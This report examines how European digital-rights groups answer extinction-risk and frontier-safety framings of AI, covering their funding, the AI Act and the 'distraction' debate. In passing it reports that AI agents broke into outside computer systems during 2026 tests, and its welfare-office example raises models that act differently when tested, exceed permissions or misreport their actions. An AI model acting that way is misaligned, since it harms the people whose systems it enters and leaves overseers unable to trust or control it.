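# How European digital-rights groups respond to existential-risk and frontier-safety framings of AI

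## Who are Europe's digital-rights groups, and what are they responding to?

Digital-rights groups are non-profit organisations that defend privacy, free expression, equality and other rights where digital technology affects them. In Europe they became known for campaigning on data protection, surveillance and internet freedom. When the European Union began work on its AI Act, adopted in 2024, they pressed for bans on uses such as facial recognition in public places. Since 2023 they have also had to respond to warnings that the most advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction.

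That account centres on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Safety advocates are the organisations and researchers whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. They concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Digital-rights groups mostly work on present harms, which come from AI already in use and include discrimination, surveillance, wrongful automated decisions and exploited labour. Several of the groups hold that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or law-making given to present harms. Much of the dispute is about whether this "distraction claim" is true.

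### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of the most powerful models.
- May 2023: Researchers and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- November 2023: The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announced a safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced models, usually without the power to regulate them.
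- 2024: The EU adopted the AI Act, which entered into force in August with duties that start in stages.
- February 2025: France hosted the next big summit in Paris, which EDRi, the largest European network of digital-rights groups, attended with many of its members.
- July 2025: The European Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act.
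- February 2026: India hosted a further summit in Delhi.
- July to September 2026: It emerged that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and calls for a pause in frontier development grew louder.

### The main groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network with an office of twenty people in Brussels. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. According to EDRi's *Our Network* page, full members have an equal voice in the network's political positions and a vote at its General Assembly. Affiliates, which normally have to become members within two years, take part in strategic discussions, and observers may join the debate on positions, but neither group can vote at the assembly. The assembly also elects the board, whose members, according to EDRi's *Board* page, sit as individuals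 and do not represent their employers.

A core group of 20 active members and some close allies does much of the detailed work on AI. EDRi's strategy for 2025 to 2030 illustrates how the network reaches agreement. Staff and members went through four rounds of comments over five months, and three quarters of members and affiliates sent in their views before the assembly adopted the text in May 2025. Members also pursue their own priorities at national level. An EDRi paper on AI is therefore good evidence of what a broad coalition could agree on, but weaker evidence of what any one member thinks.

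AlgorithmWatch is a single organisation, founded in 2017 and based in Berlin, with 26 employees and interns. It has a Swiss counterpart in Zurich, AlgorithmWatch CH. It does not belong to EDRi, and its *Transparency & Governance reporting* lists no membership in any other organisation. Three people own the Berlin company, according to AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, its executive director and co-founder, holds half, while Christina Elmer, a professor of journalism, and Angela Müller, who has a doctorate in law, hold a quarter each. Müller headed the Zurich organisation when she became a shareholder, according to an announcement by AlgorithmWatch (2024).

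Much of AlgorithmWatch's work is testing AI systems from the outside. Around three German state elections in 2024, its researchers put 817 prompts to language models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and collected 598,717 responses. They found many of the same inaccuracies as the year before. On 28 August 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot began to block more than 80% of their questions about candidates, and the group takes credit for this change in its *Annual Report 2024* (2026). AlgorithmWatch therefore already studies the advanced models that worry safety advocates, focusing on the information they give voters.

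Access Now, launched in 2009, is an international group with legal entities in the United States, Belgium, Tunisia and Costa Rica. One of its leaflets lists Brussels among its staff locations. It runs a digital-security helpline for people at risk and a large annual conference, RightsCon. It is a full member of EDRi.

ARTICLE 19, Privacy International and Open Rights Group are also members of EDRi. ARTICLE 19 takes its name from the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and defends that freedom worldwide. Privacy International, a British charity, investigates and challenges surveillance by states and companies. Open Rights Group campaigns on privacy and free speech online in the United Kingdom. Amnesty International, a much bigger human-rights organisation, is an observer in EDRi and has taken part in the same debates.

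### Who pays for the work

One of AlgorithmWatch's complaints concerns the resources behind AI safety research, so the rights groups' own funding is relevant too. The groups publish it in some detail.

EDRi's income in 2025 was €2.47 million, of which 72% came from sixteen foundations and 17% from companies. Vodafone Germany gave €250,000 and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gave about €109,000. EDRi's *Funding* page limits corporate donations to 30% of the yearly budget, and any single corporate donation to 7.5% of the previous year's income. Vodafone's €250,000 is within the second limit only if EDRi's 2024 income was more than €3.3 million, or if the sum combines several donations.

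AlgorithmWatch's income was €2.01 million, 96% of which came from grants. Four funders each gave more than a tenth of the budget: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, Schöpflin Stiftung and the German federal ministry for education and family affairs.

Access Now depends more on governments. Its *Funding* page lists $2.7 million from Sweden's development agency in February 2025, part of it to pass on to other organisations, and $1.2 million from the Danish foreign ministry a year later. It also lists $300,000 from Meta and $275,000 from Apple in 2025, and smaller sums from Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Access Now refuses money from the US government. In *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*, Access Now says that no funder can influence its positions and that a significant portion of company money sponsors events. Readers may want more evidence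 than the group's own assurance, since it criticises the same companies. Still, these groups have confronted the industry while taking corporate money. EDRi, for example, took legal action against Meta and X in 2025.

Some funders support several of the groups. The Open Society Foundations gave money to EDRi and Access Now in 2025, and Schöpflin Stiftung's *AlgorithmWatch* page lists the foundations among AlgorithmWatch's backers. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 17 partners, supported 60 organisations in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. It gave EDRi about €128,000 that year and had given Access Now smaller grants in 2024. EDRi passed on more than €200,000 to members and close partners, including Open Rights Group. The groups are legally separate, but they draw on a fairly small pool of money, so a change of priorities at two or three foundations would affect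 most of them.

### The rights approach and the frontier-safety approach

The fundamental-rights approach starts with a person who has a claim against a state or a company. In the EU the claim rests on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data, equal treatment and access to a court, among other things. A lawyer using this approach asks whom a system affects, which right it touches and who has the duty to respect that right. The lawyer then asks whether any limit on the right is justified. Under the Charter, a public authority may limit most rights only on the basis of a law, for a legitimate aim, and no further than the aim requires.

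The groups ask for bans on uses of AI that they think nothing could justify. In May 2024, AlgorithmWatch told the German parliament's digital committee that Germany should ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, with no exceptions. For uses that might be acceptable under conditions, the groups ask for legal duties that an authority or court can enforce. A typical example is Amnesty International's 2026 *Open Letter*, a joint text by forty organisations against changes to the AI Act. The *Open Letter* calls for companies to keep registering AI systems in a public EU database even when they judge a system not to be high-risk. It also calls for the bodies that oversee fundamental rights to keep the power to demand documents directly from companies and public institutions.

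Finally, the groups want redress for people whose rights have already been violated, and they often bring cases themselves. For example, after Austrian police used automated facial recognition to identify people at a climate demonstration in Vienna, the EDRi member epicenter.works complained to the country's data-protection authority.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch's position paper on the subject, Müller and Spielkamp favour frameworks in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a basic right. This puts them at odds with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions.

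The frontier-safety approach starts from what a model can do. Evaluators test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or act against its operators' instructions. Developers or regulators set ability thresholds in advance. Once a model reaches one, stronger safeguards must be in place, and if nobody can provide them, release or further development should stop. This can seem reasonable even to people who aren't longtermists, because courts mostly act after the damage is done, which would be too late in an extinction, and developers can't recall a model once strangers have copies of it.

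Capability tests, however, reveal little about many present harms, which depend on where an organisation uses a system and on whom. Even a simple program can ruin a family if a tax office trusts it. The rights approach, by contrast, works best when an identifiable person or group has a grievance, and less well against a danger that has not yet hurt anybody. Impact assessments, for which AlgorithmWatch develops tools, partly close this gap because an authority or company carries them out before it uses a system. But they normally cover one particular use, whereas a frontier evaluation covers the model regardless of where it is used.

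The AI Act contains elements of both approaches. It prohibits some uses of AI and places duties on high-risk ones, and rights groups have focused most of their effort on these rules. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. It classes the most capable of these as models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks that come from such models. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the kind of threshold safety advocates favour. But the legal definition of systemic risk covers damage to fundamental rights as well as to public safety.

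### A language model in a welfare office

Suppose a city's welfare office uses a language model to read benefit claims, summarise them for caseworkers and mark the ones that look fraudulent.

A digital-rights lawyer would start with a claimant whose benefits stopped after a fraud-scoring system flagged her. The lawyer would ask whether the law allowed the benefits office to put her medical records into the system, and whether the model flags disabled people or migrants more often than other claimants in the same circumstances. The lawyer would also ask whether the caseworker could explain the flag and whether anyone checked it before the payments stopped. Depending on the answers, the lawyer might seek back payment for the claimant, an entry for the system in a public register, an impact assessment, or an end to fraud scoring.

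Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Damini Satija of Amnesty International pointed to two precedents, neither of which involved a language model. She said Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly targeted disabled people for fraud investigations. She also cited the Dutch tax authorities, whose system for detecting fraudulent child-benefit applications Amnesty had found discriminatory in 2021, and said people caught up in that case were still waiting for justice.

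A safety researcher would first ask which model the welfare office had bought and what that model can do in anyone's hands, since thousands of other customers may use it too. She would want to know whether a user can talk it into writing malicious code and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. If the office lets the model act as an agent with access to the payment system, she would also ask whether it stays within its permissions, whether it reports truthfully what it has done, and whether staff can stop it halfway. If the model proved too capable for its safeguards, she would want the developer to withhold it from every customer, including the welfare office.

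These inquiries can easily produce opposite results. A model that passes every test for dangerous abilities may still cut off benefits to the wrong families. An office may also treat its claimants impeccably while using a model that helps a criminal in another country break into a hospital's network.

### Differences among the groups

The groups do not share a single position on existential risk. They often sign the same letters, and EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ARTICLE 19 all signed the 2026 letter on the AI Act. Privacy International and Open Rights Group did not sign it, though that need not mean they disagreed. The shared signatures show agreement on that letter's demands and little else.

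Some groups have also written far more on the subject than others. AlgorithmWatch has published a long position paper on longtermism and artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with general cognitive abilities. In it, Müller and Spielkamp write that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the way others reason about them. Satija was harsher in 2023, when she spoke of "speculative discourses" about existential threats. EDRi's account of its AI work in 2025 focuses on the AI Act's prohibitions, biometric surveillance and the Commission's plans to loosen the law. One therefore cannot assume that Access Now or EDRi's 47 members would endorse AlgorithmWatch's philosophical case against longtermism.

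## Do the groups see extinction warnings as an industry strategy?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that extinction warnings are an industry strategy. Access Now has made the milder claim that such warnings suit companies that want to avoid strong regulation. EDRi appears to have published no reply to the best-known warning, the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

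### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ...".

The statement describes no scenario and proposes no policy. The center kept it short so that people could voice concern about the most severe risks more easily. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, found it too vague, complaining in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that it did not explain how eight billion people might die. A signature also doesn't show what regulation, if any, the signatory wanted, so it is hard to infer motives from it.

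More than 350 people initially signed the extinction statement, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

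Of the first fifty names on the list, 22 appear with a university or research academy and 21 with a technology company. The other seven include a US congressman, Bill Gates and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. Many of these fifty are famous, so they may not be typical of all the signatories. The two main categories also overlap, since David Silver, one of the 21, gives both Google DeepMind and University College London as his employers.

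The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement but was not wholly convinced by it. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he wrote that he expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, but concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

### What the groups said in 2023

In spring 2023, soon after the pause letter, AlgorithmWatch attacked talk of AI ending humanity. Its text does not mention the extinction statement. Matthias Spielkamp said horror scenarios were "designed to distract us" from dangerous effects that needed an immediate response. Angela Müller said a pause would serve private people without a democratic mandate, and above all their profits. AlgorithmWatch called the warnings baseless and politically motivated. The group supported its claims about intent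 only by tracing the scenarios to longtermism.

However, it described general-purpose models as a huge step forward and warned that playing them down would also play down their risks, such as discrimination, cheap disinformation and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries.

Access Now published *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights* on 24 May 2023, six days before the statement on extinction risk. The group mocks "sci-fi doom-mongering", compares language models to a phone's autocomplete, and says there is no danger of them seizing power. It focuses on the surveillance of workers, welfare systems that mistake innocent people for fraudsters, translation tools that put refugees at risk, and discriminatory policing. It accuses commentators and companies of overlooking present harms, but not of doing so deliberately.

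Both groups relied partly on the belief that the danger was unreal, and later events have weakened that belief in one respect. Spielkamp gave AI systems getting out of control as an example of an "extremely unrealistic" risk, but in 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. Those break-ins were very far from extinction, but they mean that loss of control is no longer purely fictional.

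Amnesty International answered the statement directly in June 2023. Its *Global* (2023) describes a "brutal double irony". The people warning about the end of civilisation included the heads of the companies building the technology, and those companies had the power to make it benefit people, or at least do no harm. This criticism applies even if the executives were sincere.

The most relevant EDRi piece is *All eyes on EU*, an opinion article of 12 July 2023 by Sarah Chander, one of the group's senior policy advisers. Chander (2023) writes mainly about police surveillance and does not mention extinction, so the article does not show whether she agreed with AlgorithmWatch. She describes a different corporate strategy, in which companies wanted a loophole in the AI Act that would let them decide for themselves whether their systems were significant enough to fall under the rules for high-risk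 AI.

Critics outside the groups often called the warnings a deliberate distraction that spring. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Science Media Centre that the claims served as "a distraction technique" for big technology companies. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, thought the statement looked like a media stunt, according to Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, told Popular Science the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

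The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* quotes a related argument from Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research group. She said that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about hypothetical systems. In spring 2023, AlgorithmWatch endorsed recommendations on general-purpose AI from a group of experts that included Gebru and Myers West, so some of the agreement among these critics is between colleagues.

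By 2024 Access Now had moved closer to them. Its *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* blames organisations close to effective altruism, a movement with very rich donors that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for turning public attention to speculative risks. The paper says that this, together with other pressures including industry lobbying, suits "industry actors who would rather avoid strong regulatory interventions". Access Now thus holds that companies benefit from the warnings, but it presents advocacy groups, rather than the companies, as their main source.

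### Kayser-Bril's argument

The fullest version of the industry-strategy argument appeared in AlgorithmWatch's newsletter on 17 April 2026, where Kayser-Bril begins with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because new scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than dispute the findings directly. As long as the evidence seemed incomplete, so did the case for regulation. Other industries copied this strategy with great success.

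Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have reversed this method. They talk about a far bigger harm in the future instead of disputing the evidence of present harm. He thinks this helps them in two ways. It makes discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes look minor beside the end of civilisation, and it lets the companies argue that only they, as the makers of these systems, can control them. They also had a reason to want a diversion in early 2023, because the EU was negotiating an AI Act that threatened their profits.

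### The comparison with tobacco

Some of Kayser-Bril's material shows that technology companies still use the old method. He reports that in a March 2026 court case, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Executives of Google, which owns YouTube, had signed the extinction statement, but Meta's leaders had not. Companies, and even parts of the same company, have evidently behaved differently, so blaming "the AI industry" may be too broad.

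Kayser-Bril also observes that even the nuclear energy industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes the AI companies' different behavior as a sign of cunning, but it can also count against his argument. If companies normally gain by making their products look safe, a company that calls its product a possible threat to humanity gives up that advantage, and one explanation is that its leaders believe the warning. The comparison alone is not enough to decide between these readings.

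Two more of Kayser-Bril's examples concern Elon Musk. Musk signed the pause letter, and neither he nor any other executive who signed it then paused. That looks bad, but a sincere person might do the same if he wanted everyone to stop together and feared falling behind if he stopped alone. Kayser-Bril adds that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, an untried transport system, to block a high-speed railway in California. At most this shows how Musk behaves. His name is not among the first fifty on the extinction statement, and it would be unfair to infer Altman's or Hinton's motives from his conduct.

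### Official documents and von der Leyen's speech

Kayser-Bril writes that until recently, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven risks. He cites a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document, and says such texts never list societal collapse as a risk.

This is doubtful for the United States. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House's main report on AI from October 2016, described machines escaping human control, with extinction as the worst outcome. It advised that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy. Kayser-Bril may have had a different document in mind, and his broader point still holds. Officials knew of the idea in 2016 and set it aside, but by 2023 they were repeating it in major speeches. However, language models had also improved enormously in those seven years, which could explain the change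 without any industry strategy.

His most important evidence is the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) gave on 13 September 2023. He says that she reused the existential-risk framing, "a few seconds later" praised the voluntary rules that big AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months afterwards pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

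Von der Leyen did quote the extinction statement in full, as an example of "very real threats". Kayser-Bril attributes it to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but von der Leyen more accurately credited hundreds of developers, academics and experts. She then urged Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act, a binding law, as soon as possible, proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, and offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers.

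Von der Leyen mentioned only after all this, about 350 words and more than two minutes later, that seven American companies had agreed to voluntary rules. She used them as an example of open dialogue with developers. In Europe, she said, companies would voluntarily commit to the principles of the AI Act before it came into force. She therefore presented voluntary promises as an interim step before the law, not a replacement for it. But she also wanted technology companies to sit on the new panel beside scientists and independent experts, which fits Kayser-Bril's view that the makers of AI have come to seem indispensable.

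The claim about watering down has the least support. Kayser-Bril does not name a measure that was weakened. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the Act at the end of 2023. The Commission's plans to loosen it, which occupied EDRi in 2025, came roughly two years after the speech, when governments had other reasons to loosen digital rules, such as worries about Europe's competitiveness.

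### Lobbyists and the final AI Act

In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the speech's plans to cut bureaucracy but objected to its "pessimistic portrayal of AI". DIGITALEUROPE represents many companies that do not build frontier models, so its view may differ from that of OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, its reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry shares a strategy of getting politicians to talk about extinction.

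DOT Europe, which represents leading internet companies, asked members of the European Parliament not to extend new rules to all general-purpose AI. It called such rules disproportionate and a hindrance to innovation. This is ordinary lobbying for lighter duties, much like the loophole that Chander described, and it does not depend on extinction warnings.

The AI Act places extra duties on the largest general-purpose models, so if the companies issued their extinction warnings to avoid binding rules, they failed. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, shares much of the groups' hostility to such warnings. Its paper *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) welcomed the absence of human extinction risk from the Act and concluded that the alarm had not swayed EU regulators.

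Safety advocates cannot take all the credit for the extra duties either. AlgorithmWatch reported in spring 2023 that the member states had agreed in December 2022, months before the open letters, that the Act should specifically regulate general-purpose AI. AlgorithmWatch itself wanted developers to have duties from the first stage of a model's development.

Another version of the argument is that big companies want regulation because it shuts out smaller rivals. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, found it unusual for technology leaders to call for more regulation of their own business and advised the public to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading". Requiring every developer to hold a licence, which several speakers supported at the US Senate hearing, could shut out smaller firms because large ones can handle the paperwork more easily. The AI Act's computing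 threshold favours small developers, because most of them never reach it.

### Benefit and intent

It is easier to find evidence that companies profit from extinction warnings than evidence that they issue them in order to profit. Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023) says the warnings feed corporate hype and may be a "smokescreen" that hides more pressing risks. As an example of the continuing AI race, it cites Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, which came less than four months after Anthropic's chief executive signed one of these warnings. The warnings clearly did not deter Amazon, but this does not show that they attracted the investment.

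*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) gives better evidence of influence. Von der Leyen had repeated company leaders' claims about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and more than 200 scientists and scholars asked her to retract them. The signatories saw these claims as tied to the leaders' financial interests. But the Commission was drawing on promises rather than extinction warnings, and the policies that Shrishak and Birhane criticise promote AI through more data centres and wider use in government. Companies seem to gain whenever politicians believe that enormously powerful AI is near, whether warnings or promises persuaded them.

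Proving intent would require a different kind of evidence. The public knows what tobacco executives were planning largely because lawsuits forced the release of their internal papers. Kayser-Bril cites no such papers from an AI company, and he acknowledges the gap. He imagines a secret meeting in spring 2023 but thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the extinction story worked and pushed ahead, while politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. This claim of opportunism is much weaker than Spielkamp's "designed to distract", and it could be true even if the executives are truly afraid.

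The signatures from universities count against the stronger claim. A professor may own shares in a company or hope for a grant from one, but that is unlikely to explain why so many academics signed, including climate scientists and a constitutional lawyer. Thomas traces the basic worry to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so companies did not invent it. They could still have made use of other people's honest fears.

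Defenders of the statement also deny that they wanted to push present harms aside. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that it was crucial to address the negative effects people already felt. Popular Science quotes Hendrycks as saying that it would be equally reckless to ignore present harms and to care only about them. The 22 words that von der Leyen quoted contain neither assurance.

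### Warnings from inside the companies

In autumn 2026 some of the strongest warnings came from people leaving the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio, one of the first names on the 2023 statement, urged safety-minded staff to leave.

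These acts do not look like part of a company strategy. Someone who resigns gives up a well-paid job, and an accusation of irresponsibility gives regulators a reason to step in. So the resignations are good evidence that some people close to the technology truly fear it. They do little to explain why Altman or Amodei signed the statement three years earlier, since an executive can benefit from fears that an employee sincerely holds.

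Warnings from employees who stay at AI companies are more ambiguous. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Someone who shares Kayser-Bril's view could reply that such reports also advertise how powerful those models are. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. A long delay would be better evidence of sincerity than signing a public warning, because it would cost either company a great deal of money.

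## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Extinction warnings could push present harms aside even if everyone who issues them is sincere. The journal *Nature* argued this in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's appeal to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AlgorithmWatch and Access Now had made similar complaints that spring.

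"Attention" can mean several things here, and the distraction claim may be true of some and false of others:

- People may worry less about discrimination or surveillance after hearing about extinction. Researchers can test this by showing warnings to some people and not to others.
- Journalists may write about extinction instead of present harms. A count of articles shows how much coverage each subject gets, but the count has to run over time to show whether one subject gained at the other's expense.
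- Donors may move money from rights work to safety work. Good evidence would be a foundation that cut one budget to pay for the other.
- Ministers, officials and legislators may spend time on extinction that they would have spent on present harms, or pass weaker laws against those harms. Agendas, staffing plans and interviews with officials could show this.

Extinction can get a lot of attention without drawing it away from present harms. The attention may come from subjects unrelated to AI, and worry about one danger of a technology can make people more alert to its other dangers.

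### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

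In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential threats. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The February experiment covered only capability, the May experiment covered likelihood and impact, and the June experiment covered all three. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered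 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (scale 1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
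| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their worry about immediate harms. In February, the warnings even increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms. Participants in the June experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

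The fall of 0.42 points in May only just missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger, but half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment could not have shown whether British readers reacted differently. Nothing in the article indicates that they did. Still, the May experiment was the only one that included Europeans, and it gave the least reassuring result. None of the three experiments included anyone from an EU country.

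The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people read five headlines, which is very different from months of news coverage. A rating scale lets someone give every danger a high score, whereas a minister has to decide which one to deal with first. The February and May experiments did include rankings, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

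This is still fairly strong evidence that extinction warnings don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses, but it is of little help in judging how they affect institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

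### News coverage and web searches

Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, 7.2% mentioned existential risks, 32.9% mentioned risks to rights or legal problems, and 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in at least 13% of the articles. European outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often, in 9.0% of articles, but mentioned legal and rights problems in 34.3%.

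One present harm, environmental damage, received much less coverage. Only 1.9% of the articles mentioned it, including the energy and water that data centres use, so existential risk received about four times as much coverage.

These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they selected, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. They used a language model to sort the harms into categories, and in a check against 1,060 examples labelled by people, it put 14.6% into an irrelevant category. German or French newspapers may have covered the subject differently. Most importantly, the totals combine almost three years of news, so they do not show whether stories about privacy became rarer when the extinction warnings came out in spring 2023.

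Journalists may draw attention to present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news stories with research papers on AI risk and finds that the press puts more emphasis on tangible harms to society, including misinformation.

Web searches give a better picture of change over time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on an analysis from late 2023 that looked for signs of distraction in five places: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI-ethics advocates, grants, and the history of environmentalism. The 2023 analysis was written by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety advocates than to their critics.

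Google searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) higher after the wave of extinction coverage than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and that wave. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by the same amount. Prominent critics of the industry, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, appeared to gain Twitter followers faster than before.

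Interest in AI as a whole was growing at the time, which could explain these increases, so the 2023 analysis used a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction coverage from that growth. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright". The analysis names copyright as the only possible exception to the good news, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, with a margin of error that excluded zero.

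The model assumes that no other hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which the author admits is probably false. The searches and follower counts make it very unlikely that interest in present harms collapsed, but they cannot rule out that it would have grown faster without the extinction warnings.

### Funding

Safety work now receives far more money than European rights work. Coefficient Giving, a US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports rights and social-justice groups, has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. A single Coefficient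 Giving grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is roughly ten times that amount.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the two funders support different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving pays for computing power and for researchers AI companies also want to hire, and it funds work well beyond Europe. The groups supported by the European fund also have other sources of money. EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, for example, get most of their income elsewhere.

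A gap is also not evidence that anybody moved money from rights to safety. Rights funding has been growing too. The European fund raised €10 million from 18 partners in a year and a half, a large sum compared with all it had awarded in its history. In the United States, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur have promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that benefits people and communities (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The coalition's first round of grants was much smaller, at $18 million (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*).

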